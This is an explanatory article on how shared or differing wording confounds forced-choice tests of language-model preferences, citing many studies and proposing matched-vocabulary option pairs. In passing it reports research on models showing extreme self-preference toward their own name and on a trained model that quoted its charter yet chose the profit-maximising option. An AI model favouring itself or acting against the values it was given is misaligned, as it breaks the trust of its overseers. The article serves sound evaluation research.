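# Controlling for word overlap when measuring language-model preferences

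## What a forced-choice preference test measures and where wording enters

A forced-choice preference test measures what a large language model (a system that learns from text how to continue text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) tends to favour. Researchers show the model a question with two or more written options and require it to pick one. They repeat this over many questions and treat the share of picks as a measure of preference, such as for cheap goods over expensive ones or for following rules over making a profit. A model that rates honesty and helpfulness separately can give both the top score, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that researchers can hardly infer a model's priorities unless they make such values compete. The same paper warns that binary choices also introduce artifacts, because answers become highly sensitive to framing. Wording is a likely source of these artifacts,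 since two options that stand for different things usually consist of different words, and a model may be choosing between the words rather than between the things they stand for.

### From a prompt to a preference score

In a forced-choice item, the model must pick one of two or more written options. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a typical prompt. The model reads two descriptions of the state of the world, labeled Option A and Option B, and must answer with only the letter of the one whose implied state it would prefer. A second version lets the model reason before answering.

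Researchers can read the answer in two ways. One is to have the model answer many times and count how often it picks each item. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) labels the items in each pair with two random capital letters, shows the pair in both orders under each of several prompt phrasings, and queries the model a fixed number of times. Each reply counts as a win for the item whose letter it gives, and replies with neither letter are discarded.

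The other way is to read the probabilities directly. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and exponentiating and normalising these scores gives the probabilities. If the whole answer is a single token, A or B, then

ln(p_A / p_B) = z_A − z_B

where z_A and z_B are the two logits. With only two permitted answers the left-hand side is the log-odds of A, ln(p/(1−p)). Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, build their portfolio-choice experiments on this fact: in a one-token choice, the logit differences completely determine the model's ranking of the options. The two readings need not agree, though. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites work in which the option with the highest first-token probability frequently differed from the one the model went on to write.

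Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of questions, mostly from Quora, asked each model which question it would prefer to answer, and made it answer the one it picked. Each model saw 900 pairs across ten categories. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the picks. This assigns every question a strength β such that the log-odds of picking A over B equal β_A − β_B + α, where α accounts for any bias towards the option listed first. The last step is to average over the questions in each category. The gap between the most and least favoured categories was typically over 600 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so the favourite wins about 97% of the time.

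*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) uses a different format. The researchers gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good words (love, peace) and bad ones (hate, war), and told it to write one of the names after each word. The score is the average proportion of words that the model assigns in its own favour, so 0.5 means no preference. A model that wrote "GPT" after every word would also score 0.5 if the list had equal numbers of good and bad words, so favouring one name regardless of the word would not count as self-preference. In 80 queries through the public web interface, GPT-4o scored 0.984 against Gemini. In 240 queries through the programming interface, it scored 0.527, no different from chance. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o had no information there about which model it was. The score rose to 0.943 when they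 added a line telling it that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.002 when they told it that it was Gemini.

### Side, stance and word recognition

Such a score can mix different things, which an invented example helps to separate. Suppose developers train a model further on documents that favour repairing household goods. To test whether the model now favours repair, they write: "The kettle has a small fault: its switch is loose. What should the owner do?" The options are "Repair it, since the fault is small" and "Buy a new one today".

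An option's side is the position it expresses, here repair or replacement, regardless of its letter or place in the list. A model's stance is its tendency to choose one side across different wordings of the same issue. Word recognition is choosing an option because its words are familiar, or associated with the question or the training text, regardless of its side. If the model picks the first option, the reason could be stance or word recognition.

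By definition, a stance must hold across different wordings. A model that picks repair whenever the word "repair" appears, but shows no preference between mending the switch and throwing the kettle out, does not have a stance on repair. The distinction matters to developers who train on such documents because they want the choice to carry over to cases where the documents' phrases do not occur, and only a stance does that. It may still be artificial as a claim about mechanism, since a model may learn everything it learns from text through words.

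Real experiments resemble the kettle example. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on different sets of value documents, which are texts written to teach a model a value, a rule or an expected behavior. One set explained certain cheese preferences by affordability, the other by attachment to American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy consistently preferred the more affordable items in areas such as art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-America political positions. Whether these results reflect stances depends in part on how much the test options repeat the documents' vocabulary.

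A model can be familiar with a document's words without making the choice the document recommends. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about a charter for dispatching trading ships and then applied reinforcement learning. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted charter phrases verbatim that it had seen only in those documents, but still picked the profit-maximising crew.

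### Three overlaps

Lexical overlap is the share of words that two texts have in common. A common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. A forced-choice item involves three pairings of texts, so the term is useful only when the two texts being compared are named.

The first kind of overlap is between an option and the question. "Repair it, since the fault is small" repeats "fault" and "small" from the question about the kettle, while "Buy a new one today" repeats only "a". A model that favours words already in its prompt will pick repair. Lehr and colleagues faced this problem because the line "You are ChatGPT" puts one of the two answers into the prompt, so they also tried "You are not ChatGPT". If the mention alone produced the preference, the negated line should have had the same effect as the plain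 one. It did not, and it often strengthened the preference for the other model.

The second overlap is between the option and the training text. In the invented case, "repair" appears often in the documents, while "buy" and "new" presumably appear less. A similar effect may explain one result from the self-preference experiments that used the names of company heads. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured Sundar Pichai of Google over Sam Altman of OpenAI at 0.963 when told that it was Gemini, and at 0.949 when told that it was the competing model. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the fame of each name anchored the choice.

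Researchers can measure this second overlap if they have the text. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) studies steering, in which researchers derive a direction in a model's internal activity from short texts and push the model along it. To see whether the resulting shift on a questionnaire reflected a disposition or shared words, the researchers computed the Jaccard index between each of those texts and each questionnaire item. For one direction, the highest index was 0.400, as high as for a direction built from the questionnaire's own items, and the paper concedes that shared words are a serious objection in that case.

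In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) deliberately linked the test items to the training text. For each of 2,671 test questions about AI conduct, they generated an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar scenario takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. They trained separate models on each kind. They also held out 1,503 questions that had no matching documents, which helps prevent near-copies of the test items from affecting the results but is less effective against a general vocabulary of good conduct.

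The third overlap is between the two options, and more of it is better. The first two overlaps do harm only when they differ between the options. If both options contain exactly the same words, each shares the same words with the question and with the training text, so this works without anyone having to see the training text. In the kettle example, two such options are "Repair the kettle rather than replace it" and "Replace the kettle rather than repair it". Both use the same seven distinct words, so their Jaccard index is 1, whereas the original two options have an index of 0.

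Linguists have worked this way for some time, using minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in a single linguistic feature. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) traces their use from Marvin and Linzen's tests of grammar in 2018 to BLiMP, a benchmark with 67,000 pairs. Matching the words does not make the options equal in every respect, since one still opens with "Repair" and the other with "Replace". *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* also cautions that a match in sentence form can matter where overlap in content words is low.

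### The choice as a sum

On the log-odds scale one can write the choice on a single item as a sum:

log-odds of picking repair = S + W + D + E

S is the stance. W is the word effect, which is the effect of the repair option's words on the choice minus the effect of the other option's words. D is the effect of the order of the options and their letters, and E is noise, including anything specific to this item. Adding these terms is a simplification, since a word may have a stronger effect in one question than in another, but it is close to what researchers already use. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) splits a model's choice between two words, such as Agile and Waterfall, into a base preference for one word, the framing of the source that recommends it, its position and a residual. Fitch points out that swapping the order of presentation does not separate the vocabulary preference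 from the choice of source.

Suppose one model has a real stance, S = 1.5, and no word effect. A second model has no stance, but the word "repair" gives it W = 1.5. Without order effects or noise, both have log-odds of 1.5 on the unmatched kettle item, so both pick repair 82% of the time.

More items of the same kind do not help. Over N items the average is S + mean W + mean D + mean E. Showing each item in both orders largely removes D. The noise shrinks with the square root of N: if its standard deviation is 1, a hundred items leave a standard error of 0.1 and ten thousand leave 0.01. But W has the same sign every time, because the repair words always stand in the repair option. The average therefore settles on S + mean W. Add any constant to S and subtract it from W, and every predicted choice stays the same, so the data cannot favour one split over another. With ten thousand unmatched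 items a researcher knows the sum to two decimals and nothing about its parts. On the matched item W is about zero, and the two models separate at once: 82% for the first, 50% for the second. (Crossing the words with the sides allows an estimate of W as well.)

The usual robustness checks mostly leave W unchanged. Tice and colleagues average over eight prompt formats, which vary the answer order and small details such as "Response:" for "Answer:", but the options keep the same words. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that a model's preference rankings correlate highly across changes in capitalization, punctuation, spacing and typos, and across seven languages. This is good evidence that the rankings are not just noise. Translation replaces the words, but the repair option still contains the French word for "repair", which may have the same associations.

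Rewording within a language is a harder test. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), paraphrasing a political questionnaire preserved the overall differences between languages but changed the size, and sometimes the direction, of individual models' shifts. The authors collected the original and paraphrased responses separately and do not attribute the differences between them to wording alone.

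In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) created the same ambiguity on purpose. They showed models 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user's choices in which a value always appeared with a surface feature, such as non-maleficence with formal language, so both predicted the choices equally well. Then they swapped the pairings and asked what the user would pick. On average, nine models followed the value in only 0.30 of cases. The models were predicting a user's choices, so the figure does not carry over to their own preferences, but it is a reason not to assume that values contribute more than surface features when a test cannot separate the two.

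### Why an answer key helps

Word effects also occur in tests of knowledge, but those tests have correct answers, so researchers can detect the effects by writing items on which the familiar word is wrong. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) does roughly this. Its prompts contain a rule that changes which word is correct, while a more usual word competes with it. The paper measures the usual word's initial advantage as a difference of log-probabilities under an ordinary prompt without the rule. In all 11 models, conflict with the usual word lowered the average preference for the correct one.

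A preference item has no rule that makes one option wrong. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) includes choices between café names, colour pairings and melodies, where neither option is a mistake. The kettle item has no wrong option either, and it has a further problem. The developers hoped to see a Preference for repair, so a result of 82% for repair gives them no reason to look further.

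Wang and colleagues count the lack of an obvious right answer as a strength of their design, because a model that detects the test cannot easily infer what the testers want. That seems correct, but it also means there is no answer key to check the picks against. They acknowledge that features which merely correlate with their labels could drive the preferences they found. This could happen with "leisure" questions, the top category for nearly every model. A language model wrote those questions from essays that the tested models had produced, while the questions in the other nine categories came from Quora. Wang and colleagues told the writing model to imitate real users, so the difference in phrasing may be slight, but if it is not, the picks alone would not reveal it.

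## Evidence that models pick options by their words

The oldest and strongest evidence comes from tests of language understanding, because an answer key makes the effects of wording detectable. The evidence on attitudes is newer and more limited, and some of it suggests the opposite.

### Tests with correct answers

Each example in SNLI, a dataset from 2015, pairs a photo caption (the premise) with a second sentence (the hypothesis). A system has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the caption, contradicts it or does neither, which should be impossible without the caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple text classifier, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. fastText is close to a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order, though it also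 uses pairs of neighbouring words. It labeled 67.0% of the hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

The reason is how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They saw a caption and had to write one sentence of each kind. Many wrote contradictions by using a negation, so "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction. "Sleeping" did too, because it rules out most of what people do in photographs. For a sentence that follows from the caption, workers often chose a more general word, such as "animal" for a dog. A researcher who writes several hundred options in favour of repair and several hundred against it will also have habits of wording.

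Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, traced a stronger model's success to a similar source. Their test gives a claim and a reason for it, and asks which of two further statements connects the two. BERT, then among the best language models, got up to 77% right, three points below untrained people. But in 64% of the items, the word "not" appeared in only one of the two statements, and that statement was the right one 61% of the time. Other words also helped predict the right answer. Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the same two statements, but with the claim negated and the right answer switched. After this change, no word in the statements could predict the answer, and BERT's best run fell to 53%, about the level of guessing.

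Later models are much better at these tasks, but many of them can still find the right option without the question. *Does Question Really Matter?* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with and without the question. Guessing among four options gives 25%. On HellaSwag, a test of how everyday scenes continue, InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% without the question and 89.2% with it. Qwen2-72B scored above 50% without the question on four of the six benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, almost every model kept more than half of its normal score, though a model that normally scores 50% would keep half of it by guessing. The study left out chat models, which may refuse an input that contains no question.

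Cao and colleagues tested three explanations they thought likely. Shuffling the options barely changed average accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a science test (38.37% to 38.19%), so the models were not simply favouring the positions where right answers happened to appear. To test whether models favoured the right answers whatever the alternatives, the researchers kept each right answer and replaced the three wrong ones with wrong answers to other questions. Qwen2-72B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%, so the right answers' own popularity explains some of the effect but apparently not most of it.

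The remaining possible explanation was contamination, meaning that the test items had been in the training data. Cao and colleagues trained base models on test items and found that accuracy without the question rose with the number of these items in the training set, with correlations above 0.9 on all three benchmarks. They also trained LLaMA-2-7B on 15 MMLU subjects and held out another 15. Accuracy without the question rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on the trained subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% on the held-out ones. They conclude that contamination is the main cause.

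This shows that contamination can produce the effect, but it is weaker evidence that it did so in the released models, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. The rise of almost nine points on the held-out subjects also needs another explanation, since the model had not seen those items. The same experiment with LLaMA-3-8B on a Chinese benchmark gave a rise of only 2.4 points. Replacing the wrong answers also removes both the remembered combination of options and any clues the model could get by comparing the original four. On HellaSwag, for instance, people wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in wording could help identify the answer.

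Contamination in this sense often doesn't matter for preference tests, because a newly written item cannot have been in the pretraining data. It can matter if the model was trained on documents generated from the test items, as Tice and colleagues did deliberately. The smaller effect of popularity applies more generally. The study also gives some reason to think word effects can be removed, since every model scored close to chance without the question in subjects such as algebra and logic, where the options are all numbers or all true/false.

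### Familiar vocabulary and benchmark scores

Familiar words can help even when a model has never seen the item. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, used four models whose training text is public, so they could count how often any phrase occurs in it. They took every run of seven tokens in an option, looked up its count, and gave it a grade from 1 to 10 according to the tenth of the distribution in which the count fell. The average grade is the option's popularity, IPS. For each two-option item they then computed

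(IPS_right − IPS_wrong) / IPS_right

The difference in popularity between the options also matters for a forced-choice item, because it can change which one a model picks. The models did better when the right option was relatively popular, by up to 20% on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about physical objects. The gain was marginal on the grammar benchmark BLiMP, and there was none on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to.

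Ruzzetti and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of knowledge involved, since grammar depends less on having met particular phrases. The contrast may also arise partly because the two versions of a sentence in BLiMP and WinoGrande are nearly identical, which leaves little room for one to be more popular than the other. PIQA does not fit this second explanation well, though, because its wrong solutions are often small edits of the right ones.

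This correlation could arise because popular phrasings go with easy questions. The researchers therefore replaced the nouns and verbs in the items with synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database. The synonyms were generally rarer in the training text, and the right answers stayed the same. Accuracy fell by 16% to 28% of its original value on PIQA, on a word-prediction test, and on COPA, a test of cause and effect that has its own word cues. OLMo 7B, for example, fell from 85% to 65% on COPA. The relative losses on BLiMP were 7% to 16%.

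Some of this loss probably comes from damage to the sentences. WordNet lists both "mend" and "doctor" as synonyms for the verb "repair", but doctoring a kettle doesn't quite mean repairing it. Ruzzetti and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to check a sample, and it accepted 94.67% as having the same meaning, but such a small model may not be a reliable judge. The losses on BLiMP, where the swap preserves the grammatical rule, suggest how large the damage might be. If so, damage doesn't fully account for the larger losses elsewhere, and familiarity could explain the rest.

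Ruzzetti and colleagues also looked at contamination. They tried to predict which items a model would get right from standard measures of verbatim memory, such as whether it could complete an item given the first half. The predictions were about as good as assuming the model always answered correctly. So on these benchmarks, a model could benefit from familiar phrasing without showing any sign of having memorised the item.

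Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, took a more direct route and trained models from scratch on different text. They summarised the match between a training corpus and a benchmark in one number, the unigram cross-entropy:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log P(w)

Q(w) is the word w's share of all words in the benchmark, P(w) is its share in the corpus, and the sum runs over the benchmark's vocabulary. UCE is low when words common in the benchmark are also common in the corpus. It ignores word order. With models of up to 3.36 billion parameters, the corpus with the lower UCE generally gave higher accuracy on each of ten benchmarks.

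Corpora differ in quality as well as vocabulary, so Kim and colleagues also varied the match within a single corpus. They ranked its documents by how much each improved the match with seven target benchmarks. They then trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens from the best-matching 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, or from the whole corpus. For the DCLM corpus, accuracy on the seven targets rose almost linearly, by about 14 points for each one-bit drop in UCE. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. After they removed training documents that shared a run of 13 words with a test item, 3.40 points of a 4.13-point gain remained, so contamination accounts for little of the gain.

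This is strong evidence that the vocabulary of the training text matters, and it is causal in the sense that the researchers chose the text. But it cannot separate the effect of words from the effect of content. Documents that use the words of a science test also tend to explain science, so a model trained on them may score higher because it has learned more science, which is what a benchmark should reward. Value documents raise the same problem, since text that repeats "repair" also argues for repairing things. Kim and colleagues also note that UCE failed to order the corpora on grammar and arithmetic, and that nobody has yet tested whether the effect survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

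### The animal or the attitude

A model's supposed attitude towards something can be separated from the word for it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) studied whether a preference can pass from one model to another through scores alone. A small student model writes lists of invented words or of numbers with two decimals. A judge, a copy of the same base model with an added instruction such as "You love elephants", scores each list by the probability it assigns to that list. The student then trains on the scores without ever seeing the word "elephant". In 17 of 48 set-ups, the student's preference moved measurably but slightly towards the judge's animal. A shift of 0.035 on the researchers' scale, which is typical of the smaller shifts, changes the relative likelihood of the two animal names by about 7%.

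Judges with different animals disagree about lists that have nothing to do with animals, even before the student learns anything. In all 22 set-ups with invented words, each judge favoured strings whose letters overlapped with its own animal's name. With numbers, each judge leaned towards larger or smaller ones depending on its animal, but the lean did not follow the animals' real sizes.

Such a lean could come from liking the animal or merely from having its name in the prompt. To find out, Kim and Choi changed "You love X" to "You hate X". Suppose that the name contributes an amount a to the judge's lean and the liking contributes v. For sloths the two prompts then give

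love: a_S + v_S

hate: a_S − v_S

The lean largely stayed the same, though it should have reversed if liking drove it. This means that a is mostly larger than v. The lean was more likely to stay the same for animals whose own contribution was large relative to a component that all the animals shared.

A second comparison does the opposite. It keeps the words and changes only the attitude. One judge reads "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." and the other reads "You dislike sloths. You like lemurs." Their leans are

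first judge: (a_S + a_L) + (v_S − v_L)

second judge: (a_S + a_L) − (v_S − v_L)

Both prompts contain both names, so subtracting the second lean from the first cancels the names' contributions and leaves 2(v_S − v_L), which depends only on liking. With single-animal prompts, a judge who loves sloths and a judge who loves lemurs differ by (a_S − a_L) + (v_S − v_L), which includes the names' contributions. If the names contributed nothing, the same-words difference should therefore be twice the single-animal difference. Instead, the signal fell to a fifth or less of what the single-animal prompts gave, and most of what remained depended on the particular wording.

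The sums are simplified, treating liking and disliking as equal and opposite and leaving out any other changes. The same-words prompts also use milder language. In the main experiments, the judge is told that it loves elephants and thinks about them constantly. Replacing that with "like" may explain part of the drop, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it, given how well the leans persisted when the prompts changed from love to hate.

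The prompts in the second comparison are built like shared-vocabulary options, which use the same or nearly the same words to take opposite sides. The result shows how much of an apparent attitude can vanish under that control, but it may not carry over fully to forced-choice items. The judge scored lists of numbers, which have no bearing on whether sloths are nice. That leaves little for an attitude to act on, so association may dominate more than it would if the judge had to choose between two animals. The models were also small, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters in the main experiments. In the self-preference experiments of Lehr and colleagues, where much larger models chose between the names directly, negating the line "You are ChatGPT" did change the outcome.

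Kim and Choi's results give a good reason not to dismiss attitudes. They fine-tuned some judges on comparisons that named both animals in the same words and reversed only the preference. The preference carried over to comparisons these judges had not seen, which is close to what a stance requires. It was weaker in their scores of unrelated lists, at a quarter to two fifths of the original strength. The wording of the attitude also mattered for the students. A preference reached the student in five of six set-ups when the judge loved the animal, in three when the judge hated the animal, and in two when the prompt only mentioned the animal.

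### Usual associations against an instruction

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* adapts the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Its prompts set a word's usual associate against a rule. In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the task is to give a word related to "doctor". The glossary makes "forest" the right answer, although "hospital" is the usual associate. In a control prompt, the glossary instead defines a bland word, such as "class", as "forest", and the task is to give a word related to "class". Both prompts have the same two candidate answers, so the answers' length and general frequency cannot explain a difference between the prompts.

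The score is S = ln P(forest) − ln P(hospital), and the interference is the average score under the control prompts minus the score under the conflict prompt. For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, S was 16.78 with "class" and 8.03 with "doctor". The association with hospitals thus reduced the lead of "forest" by more than half on the log scale. A lead of 8.03 still means odds of about 3,000 to 1, so the model would give the right answer practically every time, and accuracy alone would not have revealed the interference.

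Across 176 items and four prompt styles, average interference ranged from 1.31 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 2.71 in Qwen2.5-7B. Interference was positive in about four fifths of the individual cases. Larger models and instruction-tuned models showed less, but the largest model tested had only nine billion parameters, so the trend is weak evidence about the far larger models in use today.

In a preference item, one option's lead over the other may be small. If a model gives an option a 50% probability, a shift of 1.31 in the log-odds raises it to 79%, and a shift of 2.71 raises it to 94%. Nobody has shown that shifts of this size occur in preference items. They may be smaller there, but they could also be larger, since no explicit rule counts against the usual associate. In the Stroop-style prompts, each additional unit of the associate's ordinary lead added only about 0.1 to the interference.

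The relation between ordinary lead and interference held for three of the four kinds of item, but not for antonyms, as when a prompt defines "small" as "big". Antonyms also had the lowest interference, at 1.16 on average. This is relevant to value questions because their two sides are often near-opposites, such as keeping and replacing. But the antonym prompts asked for a synonym, while the others asked for a related word, and this difference in wording may explain the results.

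### A vocabulary control that moved nothing

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* provides the best evidence against the claim that models pick options by their words. The study steered four models towards risk and measured the effect on two gambling-like tasks and two questionnaires. In one task, the model decides how many cards to turn over, and each card can bring a gain or a loss. A steering direction built from instructions about cards might work because it represents risk or because it represents the task's vocabulary.

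They therefore built a direction from vocabulary alone by contrasting sentences such as "I turned over 12 cards from the deck" and "I opened 12 boxes from the crate", which differ in the task's words but not in the number. They compared it with random directions of the same strength and counted an effect only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random directions' average. The vocabulary direction's effect did not pass this threshold on any of the four outcomes. Making the model's internal state more "card-like" did not make the model more or less willing to take risks, or to say that it takes them.

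This clear null result counts against the idea that any familiar word will shift any measurement, but it does not settle whether words affect the choice between options that are worded differently. In the card task the model answers with a number, and "cards" is no more associated with high numbers than with low ones. A word can favour one answer only if it is associated with that answer, as "repair" is with the repair option.

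Other controls in the same study did have a large effect. A direction built by contrasting "Always turn over many cards" with "few cards", with no mention of risk, shifted behavior on the card task about one and a half times as much as the direction built from an instruction to take maximum risks. Removing twelve such surface directions from the task instructions left only 32% of the instructions' effect on behavior (95% interval 18% to 47%). Most of the loss came from removing the quantity directions. For directions built from the model's own choices, 74% of the effect remained.

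The missing 68% may reflect the model following the meaning of "many" rather than recognizing a familiar word. In this task, taking risks means turning over many cards, and the paper acknowledges that quantity cues may express part of the intended policy. The result suggests that a measured "risk" effect can rest largely on something narrower than risk, although the vocabulary of the setting alone had no effect.

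### How words could move a choice

At least three mechanisms could produce a word effect in a model that developers have trained further on value documents. These mechanisms lead to somewhat different predictions, and some have more evidence than others.

The simplest explanation is that training raises the probability of words that are frequent in the training documents and rare elsewhere, because it rewards the model for predicting the next word. This directly affects the results when researchers score each option by the probability of its full text. An option's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so if training doubles the probability of "repair" where it occurs, the option gains ln 2, or 0.69. If two options were level before, this raises the probability of choosing that option from 50% to 67%. An option that begins "Do not repair it" would gain in the same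 way. Kim and colleagues scored their benchmarks by probability, and their results show a link between the vocabulary of the training text and the score in base models.

If the model answers with a letter, the score contains no term for "repair". The word can then affect the answer only through how the model processes the prompt. For instance, the model might treat an easily predicted option as a more plausible answer. The benchmark results on popularity make it reasonable, but not certain, to infer that familiarity affects letter answers about values in this way.

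Models can also pick an option because its words are associated with words in the question. This is a separate mechanism that needs no further training. The Stroop-style study demonstrates it for single-word answers, and the love/hate comparison shows a similar association between a word in the prompt and the scores that follow. Neither study tests whether it applies to a full sentence, such as one that repeats "fault" and "small" from the question about the kettle.

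The Stroop-style study also examined the internal activity of five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using antonym items. Copying activity from the control prompt into the conflict prompt at three words restored almost all of the lost lead. This failed when the activity for the newly defined meaning came from a different item, because the right answer's likelihood then fell even more than the usual associate's. At least in these small models, weakening a familiar word is not enough to make the model follow the prompt, and the model must also retain what the prompt says.

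The third mechanism is a general pull towards the topic of the training, which *narrow fine-tuning* (further training on text about a single subject) seems to leave. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents, a method much like training on value documents. The researchers gave each model and its original version 10,000 samples of ordinary text, averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens, and translated this average into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the result included "Culinary", although the sample text had nothing to do with food.

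Amplifying the difference made the pull easy to see. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to love cats wrote about "cozy cat coffee". An automated investigator that saw these traces identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models.

The researchers suspect the trace comes from overfitting to what all the training texts have in common. Their finding that removing the trace made a model worse on its training data and better on unrelated text supports this. Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the trace, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended lesson less well. Developers who train on a single set of value documents without mixing in ordinary text therefore have the most reason to worry.

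The study found a trace in the model's activity and showed that amplifying it changes the output. It did not show that the trace at its natural strength changes which of two options a model picks, so that effect is an inference. If the effect exists, it should boost an option that tells the owner not to repair the kettle as well as one that tells the owner to repair it, since both are about repair.

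## Writing two options from the same vocabulary

Most of the word effects described so far favour an option only if it contains words that the other lacks. A writer can therefore weaken these effects, without knowing which of them is present, by using the same words in both options and changing only how the words relate.

### From an issue to a matched pair

The procedure has six steps, shown here on the kettle item.

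1. State the issue as two sides. One side is that the owner should repair the kettle, and the other is that the owner should replace it. "Repair is a good thing" would not do as a side, because someone who wants a new kettle can agree with it.
2. List the words that mark each side, such as "repair", "mend" and "keep" for one and "replace", "buy" and "new" for the other. If the value documents are available, add the words that are frequent there and rare elsewhere.
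3. Put every marking word that the item uses into both options. One word from each list is usually enough.
4. Reverse the relation between them: "Repair the kettle rather than replace it" and "Replace the kettle rather than repair it".
5. Check that each option takes exactly one side. "Repair the kettle before replacing it" fails, since it recommends both.
6. Show each option on its own to readers who do not know what the test is for. Ask whether it favours repair, replacement, both or neither, and rewrite any option on which they disagree.

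A pair can look well matched and still fail the third step. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) uses AIRiskDilemmas, a set of two-choice dilemmas, to test its models, which were trained on texts about values. In one dilemma, a person asks an AI directly what it is, and the options are "Disclose AI identity" and "Withhold AI identity". The options differ only in their first word, but a model trained on many documents that praise disclosure could pick the first option because of that word. Changing the options to "Disclose AI identity rather than withhold it" and "Withhold AI identity rather than disclose it" would give both the same words.

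The sixth step needs human readers, because language models seem poor at using labels like "both" and "neither". *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) had two people classify models' answers to moral dilemmas, then tried GPT-4o-mini as a replacement. It agreed well with the people on answers that clearly supported or opposed an action, but it never used the categories for abstaining. A newer model labelled every answer as for or against. The study classified answers rather than options, but a labeller with the same habit might well accept "Repair the kettle before replacing it" as an option for repair.

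### Four patterns

| Pattern | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped objects | Repair the kettle rather than replace it | Replace the kettle rather than repair it |
| Swapped concessions | Save material even at the cost of time | Save time even at the cost of material |
| Swapped agents | The owner should defer to the technician | The technician should defer to the owner |
| Negation | The owner should repair the kettle | The owner should not repair the kettle |

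Swapping the objects leaves one obvious cue, which is the verb that comes first. A model that picks whichever option opens with "Repair" will seem to favour repair. A second pair removes this cue: "Rather than replace the kettle, repair it" and "Rather than repair the kettle, replace it". Now the option for repair mentions replacement first. Let S be the stance and f the advantage that an option gains when "repair" is its first verb. Leaving out display order and noise, the log-odds of picking the repair side are

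first pair: S + f

second pair: S − f

The average of the two is S, and half their difference is f. A model with no stance and f = 1 picks repair 73% of the time in the first pair and 27% in the second, so using both pairs reveals the effect of f.

The second pair also helps control for familiar phrases. "Repair the kettle" appears in the repair option of the first pair and the replacement option of the second, so any advantage it brings cancels too. Both options of the second pair open with "Rather", so both verbs are lowercase, which can matter because "Repair" and "repair" are often different tokens. But "rather than replace" appears in the repair option of both pairs, so any effect it has doesn't cancel, and it may well be a stock phrase in documents that favour repair. Some items should therefore use other connecting words, such as "instead of".

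Psychologists use similar arithmetic on questionnaires. A personality test may include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", so that an anxious person agrees with one and disagrees with the other. Half the difference between the average answers to the two kinds of statement estimates the trait, and half their sum estimates the habit of giving high or low answers whatever the statement. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this to 56 models and five traits. The answering habit accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. This habit is not a word effect, but the result shows that a test without reversed items such as "I keep my cool" can measure mostly the habit instead of the trait.

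Concessions have the same problem of order and the same solution ("Even at the cost of time, save material"). They also make both options extreme. A model that would give up only a little time to save material may dislike both options, and its pick is then weak evidence of its usual priorities. The pattern only works if both of the things in conflict are desirable, since "Repair the kettle even at the cost of replacement" makes no sense.

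When a concession such as "even if" is reversed, the new version should also keep every word. In one of Elkins and Chun's dilemmas, a repairman cannot afford surgery for his daughter. One proposal says he should save her "even if it means he must rob the store", and another says he should not save her "if it means he must rob the store". The second adds "not", drops "even" and changes what happens to the daughter, so Elkins and Chun do not attribute differences between the two framings to negation alone.

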